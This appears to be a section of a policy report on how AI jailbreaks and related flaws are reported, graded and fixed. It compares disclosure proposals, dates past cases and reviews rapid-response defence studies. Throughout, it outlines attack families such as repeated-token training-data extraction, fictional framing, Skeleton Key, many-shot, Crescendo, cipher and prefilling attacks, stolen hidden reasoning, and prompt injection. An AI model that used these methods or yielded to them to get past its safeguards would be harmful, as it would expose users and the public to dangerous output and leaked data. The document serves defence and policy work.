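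The proposal grew out of a 2024 workshop. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, participants called for a standard report format, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better infrastructure for sharing findings. Later proposals differ mainly in how much of this work they would give to a central body.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took the most cautious position, in a joint blog post in September 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they welcomed programmes that developers run themselves, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties. They advised developers to define the scope clearly, fix known weaknesses before inviting outsiders in, and make reports easy to track and reproduce,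 for instance by giving each one a unique number. They left open how companies should work together on attacks that transfer between models, which was the main difficulty with Inception.

FLARE-AI connects developers' existing programmes without replacing them. Longpre and other researchers launched it as a demonstration in July 2026. A finder fills in one form, with six required fields and up to 30 in total. The software shows only the questions relevant to the case and suggests recipients based on the answers. The finder then chooses which developers, coordinators and incident databases should get the report. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more.

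At launch, FLARE-AI could deliver reports directly to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it produced a file and a list of suggested recipients. CERT/CC is one of the connected organisations, and its involvement would bring back some of the 2025 process. Its staff will review each report they receive and, "if warranted", arrange disclosure with the affected companies. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they may also issue a CVE number, which customers could look up.

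Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a new independent body, which they call a clearinghouse. It would accept jailbreak reports all year, check each finder's identity and grade the severity of each report. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo, it would help finders publish their work and pay them from a fund to which the developers contribute. It would also help developers share fixes, for example by storing examples that they could all use to train their classifiers.

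The most centralised plan would put the US government in charge. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, appeared in June 2026, while Claude Fable 5 was offline following a government order. It recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, and the National Security Agency (NSA) run a permanent process. The two agencies would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations, test it on other companies' models and decide when the public could hear about it. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

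| | Who receives reports | Who grades them | Who learns of the jailbreak | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC's 2025 notice | CERT/CC | CERT/CC | Seven companies, then the public | None stated, published after 50 days |
| UK agencies' advice, September 2025 | Each developer | Question left open | Question left open for jailbreaks that transfer | None reported |
| CAISI and NSA process, June 2026 | The two agencies | The two agencies | Other US agencies, and the public when authorised | None given |
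| FLARE-AI, July 2026 | Organisations the finder selects | Each recipient | Those recipients, and others if a coordinator contacts them | None of its own |
| Independent clearinghouse, August 2026 | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, with outside specialists | All affected developers and relevant government bodies, then the public | "Reasonable time", with no number of days |

FLARE-AI lets people report flaws anonymously, which only three of the 12 existing systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allowed. This helps people who broke a company's usage rules to find a flaw and fear losing their accounts. The clearinghouse, by contrast, would need to know who its finders were, because it would pay them and discuss dangerous material with them. It could still accept anonymous tips and pay only people who identified themselves.

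### Who should grade a jailbreak

A single outside grader would have less reason than the developers to play down jailbreaks of their products, and its grades would be comparable between companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that all the leading developers contribute to the clearinghouse's grading rules. This would make the companies more likely to accept the grades, but it would also let them argue for lenient rules, and they would be helping to fund the clearinghouse.

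Government agencies don't depend on developers for money, but they have other interests. The NSA collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting American systems, so it might prefer to keep a jailbreak of a Chinese company's model to itself. Non-American developers may also be reluctant to cooperate with it. But DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was the only one of the seven with a published statement, even though the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sponsors CERT/CC.

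CNAS proposes that the agencies judge each jailbreak on four scales:

- Universality is the range of requests it unlocks, from a single prompt to many prompts across several subjects.
- Depth is whether it works for one message, a longer conversation, or an AI agent carrying out a long task.
- Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting answers are, compared with what people can already obtain.
- Diffusion is how many people can get hold of the jailbreak or reproduce it.

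Inception would score high on universality, because it worked on subjects from drugs to malware. It took several turns of conversation, so it would score around the middle on depth. Inception would score fairly low on unlocks if CERT/CC was right about its severity. Its diffusion score would have risen when CERT/CC published a description of the method, although a description helps attackers less than a finished prompt would.

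None of the four scales measures how many companies a jailbreak affects, which was CERT/CC's main reason for concern. CNAS would have the agencies test each jailbreak on other models, but a technique that worked on eight products could still receive the same score as one that worked on a single product. A fifth scale for the number of companies affected would solve this. It would matter most in deciding how to respond, because removing one vulnerable product from the market does little good if attackers can use the same prompt on seven others.

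Anthropic and its partners have drafted a severity framework for cyber jailbreaks, which a coordinator could adopt. Biology and chemistry would need separate work, because judging how dangerous an answer is in those fields takes different experts.

### The cost of checking reports

The NCSC and AISI warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of staff time. Repeating each test adds to the work. If a coordinator tested one technique on eight products, using 20 harmful questions and asking each ten times, it would have 1,600 answers to grade. An expert who spent three minutes on each would need 80 hours, about two working weeks, for a single report. Software can grade most of the answers, but the automated grader in FAR.AI's tests missed almost a quarter of the successful jailbreaks, so people would still have to check a sample.

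FLARE-AI could make this worse for the companies that receive reports. Reporting a weak finding widely currently takes a day of form-filling, which discourages people from doing it. FLARE-AI reduces that to a single submission, so a dozen organisations may each spend time on the same poor report. But the form also collects details that developers say they need and often don't get, such as the exact model version and whether the finder used the website or another product built on the model. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and found that people who send reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted a thorough one.

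A clearinghouse could save money overall by checking each report once for all developers, but the saving depends on their trusting its work. If eight companies each repeat the tests before acting on its grade, the clearinghouse has added a ninth check. Developers would probably accept its results more readily if it sent them the number of attempts and successes on their own model along with the grade.

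A coordinator can also limit its workload by accepting only serious cases. It could require a technique to work on several companies' models, or to obtain dangerous answers in a specified field. CERT/CC's condition that disclosure be "warranted" allows it to do this. Finders will want to know what "warranted" means before they prepare a report.

### Keeping dangerous details from attackers

A clearinghouse that stored working jailbreaks would be a more attractive target than one company's inbox, because someone who broke into it could learn how to attack every company's models. Employees could also leak or sell what they saw. The risk grows with the number of recipients, since each company or agency that gets a report has its own staff and security problems.

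FLARE-AI partly avoids this by letting finders create and download a report without storing it on the system or sending it to anyone. Longpre and colleagues also designed it to ask about child sexual abuse material at the start and direct people to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such images can be illegal. A coordinator could treat weapons information similarly, accepting a description of the technique first and asking for the harmful answers only if its specialists needed them.

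Keeping the details of a jailbreak from the other affected companies is also risky, especially when the same prompt works on several models, as Inception did. An attacker who learns the prompt can use it on each of those models with almost no extra work.

Publication is harder to time when companies fix the problem at different speeds. When CERT/CC published its notice, six companies' status was still unknown, so the notice may have described a method that still worked on some of their products. The harm was probably small, because the severity was low and the description was general. For a jailbreak that produced reliable weapons instructions, a coordinator might have to delay even a general description until the slowest company had a fix. One unresponsive company could then keep the finder silent indefinitely, unless the coordinator could publish the company's name and the dates without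 the method.

### Getting companies to respond

CERT/CC can send a notice, but it can't force a company to answer. The threat of publication is also less credible than with ordinary software, because publishing would expose users who have no patch to install.

Companies can be slow to fix even ordinary software bugs. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that the security firm Alt Security found dozens of vulnerabilities in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems. According to the firm, all five vulnerabilities it had identified publicly had fixes, while many of the dozens it had reported privately had not yet been fixed. Publicity may have made the companies act faster, or the firm may have waited for fixes before publishing, in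 which case the difference is weak evidence that publicity speeds up fixes.

Fear of lawsuits is one reason an AI company might prefer not to reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a company's records of its models' risks could later help people sue it for negligence. The same fear might keep companies from joining a clearinghouse. However, a coordinator's dated notice would put the report on record even if the company ignored it, and a prompt fix would probably look better in court than silence.

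The clearinghouse would also publish the number and severity of jailbreaks and the time to fix for each model. These figures would put pressure on slow companies without helping attackers much, and customers could use them to compare products. If a company refused to supply its dates, the list could show a blank. CERT/CC's 2025 notice similarly recorded that it had no statement from six companies, but a single notice is easy to ignore, and this one also included an assurance that companies had changed their services.

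None of the non-governmental bodies could go further than this without new legal powers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that a clearinghouse could eventually give regulators a basis for compulsory deadlines. The CNAS proposal relies on government power from the start, and its responses range from having the developer fix the jailbreak to cutting off public access to the model. Cutting off access would put pressure on the company, but a mistaken assessment could take a widely used product away from people who had done nothing wrong.

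Someone would also have to decide when a company had met a deadline for fixing a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't specify who, although their time-to-fix figures depend on that decision. If the clearinghouse accepted each developer's date, a jailbreak marked "resolved" would count as fixed even if the original prompts still worked. The clearinghouse could instead count a jailbreak as fixed only after its own staff had repeated the technique enough times to see that the success rate had fallen, and restart the time-to-fix count if the problem returned in a later model.

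## How long fixes took after researchers reported jailbreaks

No public register lists when AI companies received reports of jailbreaks and when they fixed them. The closest substitute is the research literature, because academics who break a commercial AI system usually include a short statement in their paper about whom they told and what happened next. Some statements give exact dates, others give only the month, and most cover nothing that happened after the paper was finished. Many of the cases with the most precise dates involve data leaks rather than harmful answers, but they still show how fast the same companies can respond.

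### A five-day fix that followed an incomplete one

On 11 July 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities discovered that long runs of repeated text could make ChatGPT stop behaving like a chatbot and print passages it had memorised from its training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) describe recovering more than ten thousand such passages for about $200 in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They told OpenAI on 30 August, 50 days after the discovery, and allowed 90 days before publishing. The embargo gave limited protection because other people had already found the behaviour and posted about it in early August, though they didn't realise that the text came from training data.

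OpenAI introduced a filter that rejected prompts repeating a single token (a short unit of text) too many times, but nobody outside the company seems to know exactly when. Breitenbach and Wood (2024), in *Bye Bye Bye*, an article on the file-storage company Dropbox's technical blog, write in one place that the filter was running by the time the paper came out and in another that it was introduced afterwards. Their earliest dated evidence of the filter is from 4 January 2024, so the fix took at most 127 days from the report, and possibly fewer than 90.

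Four days later, Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its own products, found a gap in the filter. It checked for repeats of a single token, the case the paper had emphasised, but missed repeated two-token phrases. Dropbox used these phrases to extract training data from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and reported this to OpenAI on 24 January. OpenAI asked for 90 days before publication and soon confirmed the findings. When Dropbox tested again on 29 January, OpenAI was blocking repeated phrases too. OpenAI let Dropbox publish on 19 March, well before the 90 days were up.

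The shortest fix documented in these papers took five days. The evidence for it is unusually strong because the researchers who found the technique retested it and got an error message from the filter. A refusal written by the model would have been weaker evidence, since a model may refuse once by chance. But the broader weakness stayed open for 152 days, counting from the first report in August 2023.

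The case also shows that the length of an embargo is a poor guide to how long a fix took. OpenAI asked Dropbox for a 90-day embargo but needed only five days to make the fix. When a paper comes out after a 90-day wait, as the one by Nasr and colleagues did, the wait alone doesn't show whether the company finished the work in the first week or the last.

OpenAI's filter protected only OpenAI's models. Nasr and colleagues believed that their attack on ChatGPT didn't work on any other commercial model they had tested, but Dropbox warned that repeated text could also affect other developers' models. Ten months after OpenAI's second fix, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried the repeated-token attack on 17 popular products. *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* reports that, as of 10 November 2024, 16 of them resisted the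 attack and one still leaked training data.

Unit 42 reports that the attack succeeded in 2.4% of attempts, or about ten of 425. The team made 25 attempts on each product, so if all ten successes came from the one vulnerable product, the attack worked there about 40% of the time. Unit 42 kept the products anonymous, so customers of the vulnerable product have no way of learning that they are exposed. The team suggests that products built on older or private models may be most at risk.

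### Hidden reasoning, reported twice in 2026

Many current models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers hide this reasoning from users, partly to stop competitors from training models on it. But their systems send an encrypted copy to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request so that the model can continue from where it stopped.

In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green found that OpenAI and Anthropic would accept one of these encrypted copies in a different conversation, or even from a different customer's account. In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), Green describes reporting this to both companies through their bug bounties. OpenAI answered that it couldn't reproduce the problem, and Green sent test scripts too late to change the outcome. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its developer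 documentation. Green, who had not managed to extract anything serious, called Anthropic's decision "fine" and took the two answers as permission to publish. He still advised both companies to stop accepting the copies across conversations and accounts.

A second team found the serious consequence that Green had looked for. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) report that in early July they recovered the hidden reasoning of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models by having weaker models from the same companies read it. They also decoded 315,320 encrypted blocks from logs that developers had posted online without knowing what the blocks contained. In them they found 182 credentials, including passwords and access keys, and 367 pieces of personal information.

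All three companies acknowledged this report, and the attacks stopped working. According to a summary that Panfilov and colleagues published with the security company Snyk, the companies fixed the problem "very quickly", largely by tying each encrypted copy to the conversation and model that produced it, which is close to what Green had recommended. Panfilov and colleagues don't give the date of their report or of the fixes. Willison (2026) noted on 11 August that the problem appeared to be fixed, so the fix came at most about six weeks after the first July tests and at most 74 days after Green's article of 29 May.

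The weakness was the same in May and July, but only the second report included stolen passwords. A company that receives many reports has to rank them, and ranking them by proof of harm is sensible. But in this case, it meant that anyone who worked out the second step could read other people's credentials for several more weeks. The fix could not undo earlier exposure, so Panfilov and colleagues advise affected users to treat anything in a shared log's hidden reasoning as already exposed.

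Customers could also reach these models through other companies' cloud services. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) describes using the same method to recover hidden reasoning from GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Microsoft's Azure, which was still "unpatched at the time of writing". More than 99% of the recovered texts matched the length the provider had reported. Panfilov and colleagues had already told Microsoft about the problem, and the September researchers reported it again to Microsoft, as well as to Anthropic and OpenAI. The August fix had not reached customers using Claude through Azure, so a repair date means little without the name of the service it applies to.

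Other techniques may expose the same hidden reasoning. *EchoCoT* (2026) extracts it while the model is using tools, when the model needs to keep its earlier reasoning available. Explicitly telling the model to keep its reasoning secret helped, but an adapted attack still succeeded 29% of the time on DeepSeek's model. Panfilov and colleagues accept that encryption can only partly hide the reasoning, because the model must be able to read it.

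### One warning sent to 28 providers

Comparing companies is difficult when each receives a different report at a different time. *Whisper Leak* (2025) comes closest to a fair comparison because the researchers notified 28 providers of the same flaw in June 2025. Someone watching a user's encrypted internet traffic could learn something about the conversation inside it. This is a privacy flaw, not a jailbreak, but the dated replies show how differently the companies responded.

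OpenAI and xAI dealt with the reported jailbreak in August, Mistral AI in September and Microsoft in October. The paper gives months but not exact dates, so OpenAI and xAI took between one and three months, and Microsoft took between three and five. Other providers declined to make changes, and several never answered despite repeated follow-ups. The paper was published in November.

The four named companies took around three months on average, but that figure makes providers as a whole look faster than they were. If those four are the complete list, only one provider in seven had acted by November, and the typical provider would take more than four months, if it acted at all. Any average that covers only completed fixes has this problem, because it leaves out providers that have not acted.

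xAI fixed this flaw within three months, but two months later, by Barton-Cooper's account, it answered an emailed report of a universal jailbreak with only an automated message. The earlier fix shows that the company had staff who could handle an outside report when they regarded it as a security issue.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated 14 ways to use prompt injection to turn Google's AI assistant against its user. Google asked for 90 days, met the researchers by video on 6 March 2025 and kept sending them questions. On 26 June, 112 days after the meeting, Google described a "focused, high-priority effort" in a statement and said the mitigations were in place. It may have made the fixes earlier, and it based its confirmation on its own testing.

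It is harder to settle who is responsible for a flaw when it depends on several companies' products. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes how AI coding agents can be led to trust an attacker's files because a model has made up a name. GitHub, which hosts such files, replied on 4 February that the flaw lay in the behaviour of the AI tools and was out of scope for its bounty. Google replied on 22 April that it had filed a bug and that the product team would decide whether to fix it. Both answers are defensible from the company's own point of view, but users of these agents would stay exposed if every company involved gave GitHub's answer.

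### What happened to reports of harmful answers

Researchers who report that a model gives dangerous or hurtful answers have seen far fewer results. In the best-known early case, Zou and colleagues used software to generate text strings that overcame models' refusal training (*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, July 2023). They developed the strings on freely available models and found that many also worked on commercial ones. In the most successful setting, the attack worked almost 87% of the time on GPT-3.5 and about half the time on GPT-4.

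The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, but the paper doesn't say when. They expected the examples they printed to stop working soon, but doubted whether anyone could adequately solve the underlying problem. In June 2026, almost three years later, Willison was still wondering whether Anthropic had ever dealt with this class of attack. Anthropic's newer classifiers seemed relevant, but blocking a few published strings would not show that a model can resist the software that generates them.

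Old jailbreak prompts become much less effective. In late 2024, Unit 42 tested versions of "Do Anything Now", once among the most widely shared jailbreaks, which tells the model to play an unrestricted character. These versions succeeded 7.5% to 9.2% of the time. Requests hidden inside stories, a more general approach, succeeded 52% to 74% of the time on the same products. Companies had apparently learned to recognise the famous prompt without blocking the broader method. The Inception jailbreak, which CERT/CC reported to companies a few months later, also relied on fiction.

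Schoene and Canca (2025), two researchers at Northeastern University, tested how six chatbot products respond to people who say they want to hurt themselves. In *`For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, they report getting harmful information about self-harm from four products and about suicide from two. The paid version of ChatGPT failed both tests while the free version passed both, so the name of the model isn't enough to identify what a researcher tested.

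Schoene and Canca state that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity acknowledged receiving their results. Northeastern University's *New Northeastern research raises concerns over AI’s handling of suicide-related questions* (2025), published on 31 July, reports that these acknowledgements were automated and that, after several attempts, the researchers had not heard from a person at any of the four companies. Other papers that say a company "acknowledged" a report may also be describing automated replies.

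*AI Models Updated to Close Self-Harm Loopholes Exposed by Jailbreak Study*, an undated item on the news aggregator Particle.news, claims that all four companies then patched their models, but it cites no source. The 10 September version of the paper still omitted the strongest prompts because the problems had not been resolved, so the claim deserves little weight.

About a year later, the same researchers tested eight chatbots on 16 mental health conditions. By then most models did well on suicide and self-harm, according to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*. They did badly on subjects such as eating disorders and substance use. Across all the sensitive questions, the latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each failed 81% of the time. The companies again did not reply to the researchers' repeated messages.

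This is good evidence of improvement on the two subjects in the original report, but weak evidence that the report caused it. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, more lawsuits followed, and the companies released new models. Any of these could explain the change. Because the companies stayed silent, the researchers could not learn when the improvement came, so the fixes took between a few weeks and a year.

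*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a jailbreak that its researchers reported to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They emailed Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, got no meaningful feedback, and then wrote to individual researchers whose addresses they found on Anthropic's papers. On 20 May they also filled in OpenAI's form and reported the jailbreak twice through Gemini's feedback button. OpenAI's support staff thanked them and passed the findings on. The paper, published in September, reported no fix by any of the three companies. It describes such findings as "inherently complex to fix", which may explain a slow repair but hardly explains the lack of meaningful feedback from Anthropic.

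*Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025) describes a jailbreak of GPT-4. The researchers had told OpenAI and Meta about it and were waiting for a response when they published.

The table lists the cases that have dates. "None found" means no published result has turned up, which is not evidence that the technique stopped working.

| Report | Reported | Acknowledged | Fixed or published | Who confirmed a fix | Variants and later tests |
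|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, harmful answers | Before publication, no date | No date | Published July 2023 | Nobody | None found |
| Nasr and colleagues, training data | 30 August 2023 | No date | Published November 2023, filter in place by 4 January 2024 | Dropbox | Repeated phrases still worked |
| Breitenbach and Wood, training data | 24 January 2024 | "Soon" | Fixed by 29 January 2024 | Dropbox | One of 17 products from various companies still leaked in November 2024 |
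| Nassi and colleagues, prompt injection | By 6 March 2025 | By 6 March 2025 | Google reported fixes on 26 June 2025 | Google | None found |
| *Whisper Leak*, privacy | June 2025 | No dates | Four companies fixed it, August to October 2025 | The finders list the fixes | None found |
| Schoene and Canca, self-harm | By 31 July 2025 | Automated replies only | Published July 2025 | Nobody | Most models resisted about a year later |
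| *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, harmful answers | April and 20 May 2026 | OpenAI's support staff only | Published September 2026 | Nobody | None found |
| Green, hidden reasoning | May 2026 | May 2026 | Published 29 May 2026 without a fix | Nobody | Panfilov and colleagues made it more serious |
| Panfilov and colleagues, hidden reasoning | No date, tests in early July 2026 | Yes, no date | Fixed by August 2026 | The finders | Still worked through Azure in September |

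All the confirmed fixes in the table concern leaked data or attacks on users. In the three cases about harmful answers, nobody confirmed a fix to the reported technique. This matches the companies' published rules, which mostly welcome reports of leaks and attacks on users but exclude reports of harmful answers. Leaks are also easier to fix, since OpenAI could block repeated text with a filter, while a model that gives bad advice on self-harm may need new training. Both explanations are probably true, but the difficulty of a fix can't explain the missing replies.

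Two exceptions outside these papers involved governments rather than academic researchers. OpenAI updated its safeguards after the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, and Anthropic built a new classifier within weeks of the US government's action over Claude Fable 5.

### The comparison with ordinary software

Software companies have far better records. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI is changing the search for software flaws, measured repair times in two long-running programmes.

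The Zero Day Initiative buys reports of flaws from researchers and passes them to the companies responsible, which have 120 days to release a fix. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the yearly median wait for a fix ranged from 96 to 119 days between 2016 and 2026. The most recent quarter's median was 148 days, but that covers only six weeks and 28 cases. Google was faster at fixing Chrome browser flaws reported by outsiders, with a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For flaws reported as found by an AI system, the 2026 median was 16 to 26 days.

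The dated AI fixes compare well with these. OpenAI's five days would be quick for any software company, the repair of the hidden-reasoning flaw took no longer than a typical Chrome fix, and the four companies that acted on *Whisper Leak* mostly did so within the Zero Day Initiative's usual range. Fast fixes are to be expected, because AI companies can change their own servers without waiting for customers to install anything. The few dated cases give no reason to think the companies are slow once they decide to act.

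The larger difference is in what is known about the share of reports that lead to a fix. The Zero Day Initiative's medians, like the average for *Whisper Leak*, leave out flaws that nobody fixed, but software programmes also publish the share that were fixed. Developers fixed 93% of the flaws that Google's Project Zero team reported from 2019 to 2021, and 94% of those found by Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws. Outsiders can't work out the equivalent figure for jailbreaks because they don't know how many reports AI companies receive.

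Reported software flaws can also go unfixed, especially when the reports arrive in bulk. By November 2026, Anthropic had sent 3,216 AI-discovered flaws directly to the people who maintain the affected software, who had fixed 165 of them, or 5%. When an outside firm reviewed the findings first, 25% were fixed. Lbath and colleagues caution that the programmes differ in the severity and age of the flaws, so the reporting method may not explain the difference in fix rates. Jailbreak researchers who write to Anthropic describe waits similar to Anthropic's own wait for overloaded maintainers.

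Incomplete fixes may also be more common in AI than in other software. Lbath and colleagues cite an earlier study of 4,080 software security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely. Researchers retested two of the AI fixes in the table, the first repeated-token filter and the hidden-reasoning repair, and found a way around each. Kuszmar's claim that Inception still works on Claude would be a third case if someone confirmed it. Two cases can't establish a rate, and people are more likely to publish a retest that defeats a fix, but these cases are a reason to doubt the fixes that nobody has checked.

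### Why the dates may mislead

Some companies fix problems without telling anyone, which makes them look slower than they are. In January 2025 a researcher found an ordinary software flaw in OpenAI's service that let an attacker use it to flood other websites with traffic. BeyondMachines' *Flaw in ChatGPT API enables reflective DDoS attacks* (2025) reports attempts to reach OpenAI and Microsoft through at least half a dozen channels, with no meaningful response by 10 January. By 21 January a commenter on the code-sharing site GitHub had noted that the flaw was gone, though neither company had acknowledged it publicly. Someone who stopped checking on 10 January would have recorded this as a report that OpenAI ignored, even though the flaw took less than three weeks to fix. Some of the unanswered jailbreak reports may also have led to fixes that were never announced.

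When a company releases a new model, someone who reported a jailbreak may make the opposite error and mistake the replacement for a fix. The Northeastern follow-up hints at this, since two older models, GPT-4o's generation of ChatGPT and Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave the most detailed harmful information of any the researchers tried. If the companies had fixed the reported weakness itself, one might expect the older models to have improved too. But the comparison covers all 16 conditions, so it doesn't establish what happened with self-harm.

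A company can also fix a weakness in its new models while still selling older ones that have it, which leaves the repair date open for people using the older models. Prefilling let developers using Anthropic's service write the opening words of Claude's answer. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reported that attackers could sometimes use this to get harmful answers. The company later removed the feature from its 4.6 generation of models, though it is unclear whether safety was a reason. Willison points out that prefilling still worked in Claude Haiku 4.5 in August 2026. Panfilov and colleagues used that model to read the hidden reasoning of Anthropic's stronger models.

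Researchers rarely retest jailbreaks because they have little reason to. A journal or conference is unlikely to accept a paper reporting that last year's jailbreak no longer works, and trying it again may get the researcher's account banned. Access to the models can also be expensive. Panfilov and colleagues spent about $30,000 on it for their whole project. As a result, most records end at publication, and a phrase such as "waiting for their feedback" stays in the paper long after it is no longer true.

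Researchers also don't report every jailbreak they find. *ADVERSA* (2026) jailbroke models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but did not notify the companies, on the grounds that the general techniques were already well known. That is understandable, but the companies may not have known that these particular versions worked on their current models. Cases like this have no report date, so they can't be included in calculations of repair times, and their techniques may be the ones that have gone unfixed for longest.

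Confidentiality could bias the record in either direction. The NDAs in Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology bounties hide quick fixes as well as slow ones. The published cases therefore come mostly from people who reported through a general inbox or a feedback button, where responses are probably slowest. Readers of these papers would struggle to tell a company with an excellent private process and a neglected public one from a company that is slow everywhere.

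Some of these gaps would be easy to close. Panfilov and colleagues could have published the day they reported the hidden-reasoning flaw and the day their attack first failed, as Dropbox did in 2024, without telling attackers anything useful. The companies could also publish both dates for jailbreaks covered by their bounties and leave out the technique.

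## How a reported jailbreak is fixed

OpenAI could stop the repeated-phrase attack within five days because a simple filter was enough. Other jailbreaks need slower repairs. A company can block a piece of text or switch off a feature, ban the accounts involved, update a classifier, or retrain the model, roughly in order from fastest to slowest. It can also use a quick repair while it works on a slower one.

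### Four kinds of repair

A filter that rejects a particular string or pattern of text may take only hours to write. It needs almost no computing power, and few ordinary users will notice it if the pattern is unusual. But it misses attacks with different wording, as OpenAI's first filter missed repeated two-token phrases. Removing a feature is more thorough because it stops every attack that depends on the feature, whatever the wording. It also affects customers who used the feature for harmless purposes. When Anthropic removed prefilling from its newer models, for example, all developers using those models lost the ability to write the opening words of Claude's answers.

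Banning an account stops one attacker, at least until they open or steal another. The jailbreak still works for everyone else, so a ban does little once somebody has posted it online. Bans can also lock out researchers who were testing in good faith. Accounts with fewer safeguards are especially valuable to a thief. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic says it lets some users, whom it vets by hand, use models without its weapons classifiers. It pays outside firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials.

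Updating a classifier can stop a family of attacks for all users at once without changing the main model. The update may take a day or, as with Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, weeks. The updated classifier can still miss techniques unlike those in its training data, and it may block more harmless requests.

Retraining the model is the slowest option. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) notes that it takes so much time and money that the safety training in deployed models is often months behind the latest attacks. Retraining may also change how the model behaves on unrelated tasks, so the company has to repeat its other tests.

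The benefit of retraining varies. GPT-6 Astra refused far more of the requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests than GPT-5.6 Sol had, but safety training made little difference in an earlier Anthropic test. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) replayed a sample of prompts that paid testers had written to get past Anthropic's classifiers. About 16% got harmful answers from a version of Claude without safety training, and about 14% from the normal version. The figure was 0.5% when classifiers checked both requests and answers. The rates were low even without safety training, probably because the testers had reworded their questions so heavily that many no longer asked for anything harmful.

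### The rapid-response experiment

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a company could stop a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. They started from the assumption that no defence would stop every attack in advance, so the company would have to watch for successful attacks and adapt. They used six published families:

- PAIR uses a second AI model to rewrite a request until it works.
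- ReNeLLM hides the request inside another task, such as completing some code.
- Skeleton Key asks the model to change its rules and give warnings instead of refusals.
- Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of a model complying.
- Crescendo leads up to the request gradually over several turns.
- Cipher attacks encode the request.

The team attacked GPT-4o and two small, freely available models, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. A separate guard model, Llama Guard 2, classified each request as one to block or allow.

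A handful of examples is normally too few to train a guard, so the team generated more. Another language model summarised the strategy of one successful jailbreak and wrote new attacks in the same style with different harmful requests. It made 1,000 attempts for each family, though many had little in common with the original. The team then trained the guard on these attacks and an equal number of harmless requests. Finally, they adjusted its threshold so that it refused about the same share of requests as before.

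After the guard had seen one example from each family, the success rate of new attacks of the same kind fell by 99.6%, averaged across the models. The success rate of variants that the guard hadn't seen, such as those with a different code or a longer run of examples, fell by 93.6%.

When the team trained the guard only on copies of the original examples, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time across the familiar and unfamiliar sets. With the 1,000 generated attempts per family, the rate fell to about 1.3%.

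The team compared the retrained guard with four other repairs, including text filters written by a language model. With one example from each attack family, the filters cut the success rate of familiar attacks by a factor of more than 15, but they were much less effective against the variants.

Peng and colleagues measured how rapid their method is by the number of examples it needs, not by hours. A company would also need time to notice the jailbreak, confirm it, test the new guard and release it. The team chose the unfamiliar variants in advance, whereas a real attacker could probe the updated guard and change tactics. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the method works may find ways around it. They also found that text inside a request could mislead the guard.

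The retrained guard refused harmless requests only slightly more often than the original, but this result may be too favourable because the harmless requests used for training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. A company's own users might make quite different requests.

### Keeping a guard up to date

Later studies tested similar methods over longer periods. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month's data and didn't update it, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% within nine months. With weekly retraining, the detector missed only 0.3% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless requests. The retraining used the detector's own earlier decisions as labels, so it needed no new human labels.

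That works only if jailbreaks change gradually. A detector that misses a completely new technique will label it harmless and then be trained on that mistake. To catch such cases, Piet and colleagues built a second system that separates a suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, adds the jailbreak to other harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. This system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and raised more false alarms, but it caught some attacks that the retrained detector had missed. The researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts. They assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, so the study doesn't show how well either system would work against someone trying to evade it.

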